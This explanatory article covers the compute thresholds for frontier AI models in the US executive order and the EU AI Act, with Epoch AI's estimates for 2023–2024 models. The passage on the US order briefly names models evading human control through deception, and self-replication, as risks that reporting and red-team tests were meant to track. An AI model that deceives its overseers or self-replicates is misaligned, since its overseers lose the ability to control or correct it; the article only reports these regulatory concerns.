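# The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds and the frontier AI models of 2023 and 2024

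## What do the two thresholds count, and what happens when a model crosses them?

The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds are legal criteria for identifying the most powerful AI models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the 10^26 threshold in the United States. Developers whose models exceeded it had to report to the federal government until President Donald Trump repealed the order in January 2025. Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act sets the 10^25 threshold, which still applies. Negotiators reached agreement on the Act in December 2023, and it is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Developers of models above the EU threshold have continuing safety duties unless they can show that the duties should not apply to their model.

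### Totals and speeds

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. An AI model consists largely of a great many numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Each adjustment takes a great many arithmetic steps. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used in training.

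Both thresholds measure this total, which is easy to confuse with speed because chip makers advertise their products in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, separates the two with an example. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that rate comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Chips run below their advertised speed in real training. At half that speed, 10,000 A100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about eleven weeks and 10^26 in about two years. With ten times as many chips, reaching 10^26 would also take about eleven weeks.

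The American order covered "integer or floating-point operations", while the European law mentions only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler would have preferred the European law to say just "operations", in case future training uses another type of arithmetic. The difference hardly matters for now, since most AI training uses floating-point numbers.

### How to estimate training compute

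For a dense language model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is about how many operations training takes per parameter for each token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4. *Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?* (2023), a paper on lip-reading models, uses this count to calculate its training compute.

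The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the rule to a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The result is 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. To reach 10^26, it would need about 170 trillion tokens, or the model and the dataset would each have to be a little over three times as large.

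*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compared the rule's estimates with a component-by-component count for three sizes of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, and found that the detailed count was 12 to 20 percent higher. This error is small compared with the factor of ten between the two thresholds, but it could affect whether a model close to either one crosses it.

A larger mistake is possible with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. The formula should count only those active parameters, because using the total overstates the compute, sometimes by a lot. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that the formula, used with active parameters, came close to a fuller calculation at every degree of sparsity in its experiments.

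Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method if the developer's best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30 percent. It also wants all operations to count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so training in a less precise number format doesn't lower the total.

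Which operations belong in the total is more contentious. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount, and recital 111, part of the law's explanatory preamble, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data along with the main training run. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude testing the finished model, failed experiments that only taught the engineers something, and the training of a large "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. The last exclusion strikes me as generous, since much of the small model's ability may come from the parent.

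Heim and Koessler argue for counting only the main training run. In their 2024 data, fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total compute, and at most about 14 percent for a large model. Developers also fine-tune so often that re-measuring each time would be a nuisance. Section 4.2 of the American order had no counting rule of this kind.

### Why count something before the model exists?

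A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, because a large run needs tens of thousands of chips and a budget in the millions of dollars, and the company has to plan for both. It can test the model's abilities only after training, when there is already a model worth stealing. In recital 112, which the Commission's guidelines quote, EU legislators relied on the fact that providers can know whether they will meet the threshold "before the training is completed". Heim and Koessler add that early warning lets a developer put strong cybersecurity in place during the run.

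They also list more practical advantages. Compute is easy to calculate, a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design, and it rises with the cost of training. On their rather optimistic assumption about chip rental prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts small firms and universities.

The thresholds are weakest as a measure of danger. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk, but each of these connections is loose. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk and defend it only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

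### The American order

Section 4.2(a) of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The order defined these models as broadly applicable ones with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

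Section 4.2(b) put numbers on this. The reporting duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single datacenter with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and internal network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

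Only the cluster figure is a speed. It equals the combined peak performance of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on the Commission's guidelines for that chip. At half its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks, so the cluster rule covered machines that could produce a reportable model within a month.

A company had to report its ongoing and planned training activities, who owned and possessed the model's weights (the learned parameters), and how it protected the training process and the weights from theft or tampering. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Until NIST, the government's standards institute, had written guidance for these tests, the company's reports had to cover any it had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real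 or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of large computing clusters had to disclose each cluster's location and computing power.

All three figures applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions. The order required the Secretary to do this in consultation with other departments and to update the conditions regularly. Section 4.2(c) also used the 10^26 figure as a temporary threshold for planned rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

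Section 4.2 did not require companies to run tests, fix faults or wait for permission. In the RAND report *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (2024), Smith, Stanley and colleagues point out that developers had to pass on test results only if they had done the tests. Heim and Koessler think the reporting duty still encouraged companies to test, since submitting an empty report would look irresponsible.

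### The European Act

Under Article 51(2), by contrast, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which place it in the Act's "systemic risk" category. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

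The provider, normally the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. This can mean notifying it before training starts. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they show how it intends to enforce the law. Under them, providers should estimate the total training compute before the main run and keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold.

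A provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. Evidence that the model falls short of the most advanced models can help, but evidence of safeguards cannot, because the Commission's view is that a model that needs them still poses the risk.

For models in the category, the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four duties on top of those for all general-purpose models:

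- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These obligations apply for the model's whole life, which the Commission interprets as beginning with the main training run. Open-source models are not exempt.

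The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. According to Smith and colleagues, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, including those released there in 2023 and 2024, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

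The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, although the European Commission has the power to amend it by delegated act. The Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026 and labels the passages changed by the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Neither this page nor the Commission's *Article 52* page, which covers the notification procedure, shows a change to its article.

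### The two duties compared

| | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | AI Act, Articles 51, 52 and 55 |
|---|---|---|
| General threshold | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | More than 10^25 floating-point operations |
| Immediate effect | Duty to report to the US government | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; duty to notify within two weeks |
| Testing | Report the results of tests already done | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing |
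| Security | Describe the protections in place | Ensure adequate protection |
| Other continuing duties | Keep reports up to date | Mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| Penalty | No fine in section 4.2 | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in October 2026 | Repealed | In force and enforceable |

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about twice the European threshold of 10^25 and about a fifth of the American threshold of 10^26.

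## How much compute were GPT-4 and its contemporaries trained with?

GPT-4 and its main competitors of 2023 and 2024 were each trained with between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the best outside estimates. These estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and the chips used to train them. Its June 2025 list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

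The table below includes every model from 2023 and 2024 for which the list gives a figure. The release months come from *Compute-intensive models*, a view of Epoch's database with notes on each estimate. The confidence labels come from the list, and the two columns after them show each estimate divided by the European and the American threshold.

| Model (developer) | Released | Estimate (FLOP) | Confidence | ÷ 10^25 | ÷ 10^26 | Basis |
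|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 2.1 | 0.21 | Chips and time |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | Nov 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 2.2 | 0.22 | Benchmark scores |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection AI) | Nov 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High-precision | 1.0 | 0.10 | Company's figure |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 5.0 | 0.50 | Chips and scores |
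| GLM-4 0116 (Zhipu AI) | Jan 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | High-precision | 1.2 | 0.12 | Size and data |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | Feb 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 1.6 | 0.16 | Benchmark scores |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | Feb 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 1.1 | 0.11 | Training cost |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | Mar 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 1.6 | 0.16 | Benchmark scores |
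| Metabrain (Saudi Aramco) | Mar 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 1.1 | 0.11 | Size and data |
| Inflection-2.5 (Inflection AI) | Mar 2024 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 1.0 | 0.10 | Comparison with Inflection-2 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 3.8 | 0.38 | Benchmark scores |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | Jun 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | 1.8 | 0.18 | Size and data |
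| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Jun 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 3.6 | 0.36 | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | 3.8 | 0.38 | Size and data |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral AI) | Jul 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 2.1 | 0.21 | Chips and scores |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | Aug 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | High-precision | 3.0 | 0.30 | Company's comparisons |
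| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu AI) | Aug 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 3.6 | 0.36 | Benchmark scores |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | Oct 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 | High-precision | 2.5 | 0.25 | Size and data |

GPT-4 was the first model trained at the scale of 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and its competitors stayed close to that scale for almost two years. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, published in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2024) argued that every model released by June 2024 was roughly at GPT-4's level, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because nobody had yet managed to put much more compute into a single model.

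Some of these estimates are more reliable than others, though a table doesn't show it. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling in its database, ranks the methods by preference. Epoch uses the developer's published figure if there is one. Otherwise it calculates the compute from the model's size and training data, or from the chips and training time. If it knows too little for either, it infers the compute from the model's test results.

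### Size and data: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published both numbers that the rule of thumb needs. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's paper on the model gives the same total, and the hardware figures are consistent with it. *Compute-intensive models* lists 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for the run, each with a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second, and cites Meta's report that it used 38 to 43 percent of that speed. At 40 percent, the cluster would have needed about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a plausible length for a large training run.

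If the rule undercounts here by as much as it did for Llama 2, the true total is about 4.2 to 4.5 × 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B would still be far above the European threshold and less than half the American one, so outsiders can be about as certain as possible that it falls between the two.

Compute estimates can be very unreliable when the inputs are guesses, as with Doubao-pro. To estimate its training compute, Epoch multiplied 6 by 500 billion parameters and 8.35 trillion tokens. The parameter count comes from a post on Xueqiu, a Chinese site for investors. For the token count, Epoch started from a claim that ByteDance had about 500 terabytes of data and used only about a tenth of it, then converted that tenth at 167 million tokens per gigabyte. The list labels the result "high-precision", but the database grades it "speculative".

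GLM-4 has a similar problem. Its developer, Zhipu AI, reported training on ten trillion tokens but didn't publish the number of parameters. Epoch used 200 billion, which it describes as plausible but took from a speculative estimate with no source. Epoch labels the resulting compute estimate "high-precision" as well. The label seems to reflect the choice of method more than the quality of the inputs, so it deserves little weight without the notes behind it.

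The grades in Epoch AI's database imply wider uncertainty. Epoch AI defines them as 90 percent intervals. A "confident" value should be right to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of about 31. Llama 3.1 405B, Inflection-2 and Grok-2 are "confident", Mistral Large is "likely", and GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o are "speculative". Taken literally, a factor of 31 either way would put GPT-4 anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but better evidence about GPT-4 in particular supports a narrower range.

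### Chips and time: GPT-4

OpenAI has published neither GPT-4's parameter count nor its training hardware. Epoch based its estimate on leaked figures for the number of chips, how long they ran and how efficiently OpenAI used them.

*Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 A100 chips. For the training time, Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, an Epoch analysis from December of that year, still used 90 to 100 days. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an anonymous web page that reproduces the leak, has the same chip count and duration, and adds that the chips ran at about 32 to 36 percent of their peak speed. It attributes part of this low utilisation to failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved checkpoints. With the A100's published peak speed and the middle of each leaked range, the calculation is:

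25,000 chips × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.34 × 8.2 million seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Using the low ends of both ranges gives 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and using the high ends gives 2.4 × 10^25. The leaked total is 2.15 × 10^25, which is probably why some lists put GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 and others at 2.2 × 10^25.

Much of the leaked information about GPT-4 traces back to SemiAnalysis. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources". They also claimed that OpenAI kept the design secret because rivals could copy it, not because it posed a danger to humanity. Epoch notes that OpenAI has not verified the reported number of training tokens, and describes its own compute figure as a rough estimate based on much less information than it has for most models.

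It therefore gives GPT-4 a much wider 90 percent interval than the leaked ranges suggest, from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The interval starts below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and ends at less than half the American threshold of 10^26. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one in ten chance that GPT-4 took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

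The leaked token count can be used to check the compute estimate. If GPT-4 processed 13 trillion tokens in training, a total of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 270 billion active parameters. This fits with Patel and Wong's description of a model that has more than a trillion parameters but doesn't use all of them for each token. Using the full trillion in the formula would give at least 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three-quarters of the American threshold. The check is limited because the numbers seem to come from the same leak and could be wrong together.

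Inflection AI, a start-up that competed with OpenAI, provided more independent evidence. In March 2024 it announced that its Inflection-2.5 model had used only 40 percent of GPT-4's training compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had already reported about 10^25 FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2, and Epoch assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much. If so, Inflection must have believed that GPT-4 took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more. This is one company's opinion of a rival's model, but the figure is well within Epoch's interval.

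### Benchmark scores: Claude 3 Opus

For Claude 3 Opus, not even leaked information was available. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) gave Claude 3 as an example of a notable model without enough public information to estimate its training compute. Epoch later estimated the compute for Opus from its test results.

Epoch AI estimates a model's unknown training compute from its benchmark scores. It first collects the scores of models whose compute is known on benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. For each available benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model being estimated, and takes the median. For Claude 3 Opus, this gives an estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

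One difficulty is that benchmark scores rise slowly with compute. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*. At that rate, a score 4 points higher more than doubles the compute estimate.

Newer models also score better than older ones trained with the same compute, because developers improve their data and training methods. A model that has benefited from such improvements will look as if it took more compute than it did. Epoch tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It doesn't use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering.

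Epoch tested the method on models with known compute by leaving them out when it fitted the curves and then estimating their compute. For the rows marked with an asterisk, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | Known compute | Estimate from scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
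| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B* | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B* | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B* | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. These figures come from only seven comparisons, two of which involve the same model. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B were both trained with slightly less compute than the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the method put both above it.

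Claude 3 Opus is in this region. An average error in Epoch's estimate would mean its true compute was as low as 7 × 10^24 FLOP or as high as 3.5 × 10^25. It would be below the European threshold if the estimate were 1.6 times too high, and three of the seven test estimates were too high by more than that. Epoch also says that Claude 3 Opus is "known to be similar in training compute to GPT-4", which makes a figure above 10^25 more likely, though GPT-4's compute is also uncertain. An error is much less likely to affect whether the model crossed the American threshold, because the estimate would have to be more than six times too low, and the worst underestimate in Epoch's test was by a factor of 2.1.

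GPT-4o's estimate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is further above the European threshold of 10^25. It would have to be almost four times too high for the model to fall below that threshold, and only the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was off by that much. It would have to be 2.6 times too low for the model to reach 10^26. Neither is likely, but an error by a factor of 5.0, the upper end of Epoch's interval, would mean that GPT-4o was trained with either less than 10^25 FLOP or more than 10^26.

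### Close calls at 10^25

Inflection AI reported that it had trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100 chips for "~10²⁵ FLOPs". Epoch AI counts this figure as high-precision, but it is rounded, and the European presumption applies to models trained with *more* than 10^25 FLOP. The figure therefore leaves open whether Inflection-2 crossed the threshold.

Epoch estimates that Mistral Large was trained with 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, based on a newspaper report that Mistral AI had spent less than €20 million on training it. Epoch took this to mean roughly €20 million, with a question mark in its notes. It divided that by a rental price of €1.90 per H100-hour and assumed that the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed. The estimate would fall just under 10^25 if Mistral had spent €17.7 million, or if it had spent €20 million but the chips had run at 26 percent of their peak speed.

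Meta was unusually open about how it trained Llama 3.1 70B, yet two standard methods of estimating the model's training compute differ by a factor of 1.6. Counting operations from its 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 7 million H100-hours Meta reported give 9.98 × 10^24 at 40 percent utilisation, just below the European threshold of 10^25, and would exceed it at 41 percent. *Compute-intensive models* lists 7.9 × 10^24, the geometric mean of the two results. In its guide, Epoch prefers the operation count when the inputs are known, because it requires no guess about utilisation, and by that method the model is below the threshold.

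Quite a few other models of the period have estimates just below 10^25:

- PaLM 2, Google's main language model of May 2023, is at 7.3 × 10^24, based on a parameter count and a token count that leaked to the broadcaster CNBC.
- GPT-4o mini is at 7.4 × 10^24 from benchmark scores, with a 90 percent interval that reaches 2.05 × 10^25.
- Reka Core, from the start-up Reka AI, is at 8.4 × 10^24, on the assumption that the company ran all its chips for two months at half their peak speed.
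- Grok-1.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is at 9.3 × 10^24. Epoch got this by taking the geometric mean of its estimates for the models before and after it.

An ordinary estimation error could put any of these on the other side of the threshold. Epoch AI lists 22 models that it believes were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot confidently rule out that they exceeded it. For some, the interval around the estimate includes the threshold. For others, including the video generators Kling and Seedance, Epoch has too little information to make an estimate, but the model's place on a leaderboard and its developer's resources make a large training run conceivable.

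Epoch places some models above 10^25 FLOP without giving a number. It includes two video generators from 2024, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, because they produced better results than Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because both companies had more computing power. It includes o1 because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. These inferences are sensible, but Epoch labels them speculative.

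### How close did Gemini Ultra come to 10^26?

The largest central estimate for a model from 2023 or 2024 is 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, half the American threshold of 10^26. It is for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. Epoch based the estimate on benchmark results and what it calls "guesstimates" about the hardware. If the estimate is too low by the benchmark method's average error, the true figure would be about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

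*Compute-intensive models* lists 57,000 of Google's TPU v4 chips for the run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the speed of a TPU v4 at 28 percent of an H100's, or about 275 trillion FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, 57,000 of them would need about three months to reach 5 × 10^25 FLOP and about six months to reach 10^26. Google hasn't disclosed how long the training took. Six months would be long but not absurd, given that the leaked figure for GPT-4 is more than three months.

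The estimates in the table are for training the model itself. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the whole project, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final training run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence was fairly thin: the developers of OPT-175B, a Meta model, put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and the team behind the open model BLOOM appears to have used about 63 percent of its compute on smaller versions.

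Multiplying by 2.2 raises the estimate for GPT-4 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, still well below the American threshold, and the estimate for Gemini Ultra to 1.1 × 10^26, just above it. The executive order referred to the computing power used to train a model, so the most natural reading leaves out experiments on other models. But section 4.2 did not say so explicitly, and for Gemini Ultra, whether to count those experiments could have mattered as much as the uncertainty in the estimate.

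The October 2024 edition of Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* stated that none of the models in its data were believed to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch expected the largest models to do so in 2024 or 2025 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had projected that this would happen in 2024. The first model on the June 2025 list with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025.

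Epoch's estimate for Grok-2 depends partly on its estimate for Grok-3. xAI said that Grok-2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok-3 took about 15 times as much as Grok-2. Epoch estimated Grok-3's compute from its training cluster of 100,000 H100s, and dividing that estimate by 15 gives about 3 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok-2. Even if the true ratio were 10, Grok-2 would be at less than half the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

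### What the developers haven't published

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not publish the training compute of GPT-4, Gemini Ultra or Claude 3 Opus, so outsiders can only estimate which side of a threshold each model is on. GPT-4 was probably above 10^25 FLOP and almost certainly below 10^26, Claude 3 Opus was more likely above 10^25 than below it, and Gemini Ultra was probably below 10^26.

Partial disclosures don't always narrow the estimates much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. When Anthropic made a similar comment about the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI calculated that the comment was consistent with anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, almost the entire range between the two thresholds.

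The developers don't have this difficulty, because they know how many chips they ran and for how long. Rahman and colleagues urged them to report their compute so that researchers and policymakers could follow the largest models. For most of the language models in the table, the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens would be enough to estimate it.

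## How did US officials justify 10^26?

The Biden administration wanted a threshold that no existing model had reached but that the next generation of models probably would. This explanation comes from an unnamed official at a briefing, as relayed by someone who attended.

### The "next generation" statement

The administration held the briefing online before it released the executive order on 30 October 2023. One attendee was Paul Scharre, then director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that works on military affairs. Two days after the signing, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) reported in TIME magazine that, according to Scharre, the official had said that current models would fall below the threshold and that the next generation of state-of-the-art models would likely exceed it. This appears to be the first publication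 of the statement.

TIME printed Scharre's paraphrase of what the official said, and the White House did not respond to Henshall's request for comment in time. On 2 November Scharre gave his own version in CNAS's expert annotations to the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). He wrote that "administration officials", in the plural, aimed to capture "future systems but not existing ones". CNAS also reprinted part of Henshall's article on its website. All three pages trace back to Scharre, so they count as one source.

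A September 2024 Associated Press report, which ABC News ran as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, provides some separate support. In it, the people who wrote such rules acknowledge that the thresholds are an imperfect starting point for separating today's best systems from the next generation. The report doesn't name them, and they may have written a California bill that used the same figure. Still, their explanation matches Scharre's, and there is no obvious reason to doubt his account.

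The ABC News version also describes the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a mistake that a copy on Tulane University's website corrects. That speed would be a million times the order's threshold for computing clusters.

### What the government put in writing

Section 4.2(b) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gives the 10^26 figure without a calculation or a reason. It was an interim figure, which the Secretary of Commerce could replace.

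The order also gave no reason for using the same figure in section 4.2(c), on reports about foreign customers of American cloud companies. This rule applied only if the customer also trained the model on a cluster above the order's speed threshold. Tim Fist, another of the CNAS annotators, pointed out that a foreign developer could avoid being reported by training an equally powerful model for longer on a smaller cluster.

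Scharre's comments suggest why the administration might have settled for a placeholder. He told Henshall that experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to report, and he called computing power a "crude proxy" for a model's capabilities. His CNAS colleague Vivek Chilukuri warned in the annotations that technical thresholds risk becoming outdated. Scharre responded that the order already addressed this problem by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to update the thresholds.

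In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The bureau kept the 10^26 threshold, again without explaining how it was derived. It invited comments on the figure and said it expected to update its conditions as technology advanced. It did propose changes to the cluster test, raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that all the machines be in one datacenter. It also proposed some of the missing counting rules, under which a multiplication combined with an addition would count as two operations and training would include fine-tuning.

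In the proposal, the department came closest to justifying the number when it wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It cited the April 2024 survey by Rahman and colleagues, whose projection for that year also supports the official's expectation about the next generation. But the remark comes from a passage where the department had to show that the rule would not burden small businesses, not one explaining how anyone had chosen the number.

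The department did explain at length why it wanted reports. Because it relied on the Defense Production Act, its reasons concerned national defence. It wanted to know whether American companies were developing models that the defence industry could use, and whether those models were reliable and secure against cyberattack. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons. These reasons would apply equally to a threshold of 5 × 10^25, so they don't explain the choice of 10^26.

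### What named officials said

Henshall reported that Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, told CNBC the day after the signing that companies would have to disclose their safety precautions and "allow us to judge whether that's enough". Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in a June 2024 podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) that the order compelled companies to hand over detailed safety-test information before releasing their systems, but "doesn't limit what they can develop". Buchanan's description is closer to the text of the order, which had no approval step.

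In December 2024, Buchanan explained more fully why the government needed this information, according to the event transcript *International AI Policy* (2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He said the Defense Department had funded earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons and the early internet, and its close links with the inventors helped officials understand them. Private companies pay for frontier AI, so many people in government understand it less well. He nonetheless described the administration's approach as "a light touch".

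In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said that events had confirmed his beliefs from 2021 that AI was important for national security and that computing power was central. These beliefs may help explain why the administration chose to measure compute, but none of these remarks explains why it chose 10^26.

The most direct on-record defence of the number came from Scott Wiener, the California state senator who sponsored Senate Bill 1047. The bill used the 10^26 figure and added a second condition, that the model cost at least $100 million to build. In a letter to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, Wiener called the threshold "a clear way to exclude" many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He added in the letter, quoted by ABC News, that developers' existing public models had been tested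 for highly hazardous capabilities.

Wiener gave a reason for sparing existing models, which the official in Scharre's account had not. But he was defending his own bill in the summer of 2024, so his letter can't establish what the White House was thinking the previous autumn.

### From GPT-4 to the next generation

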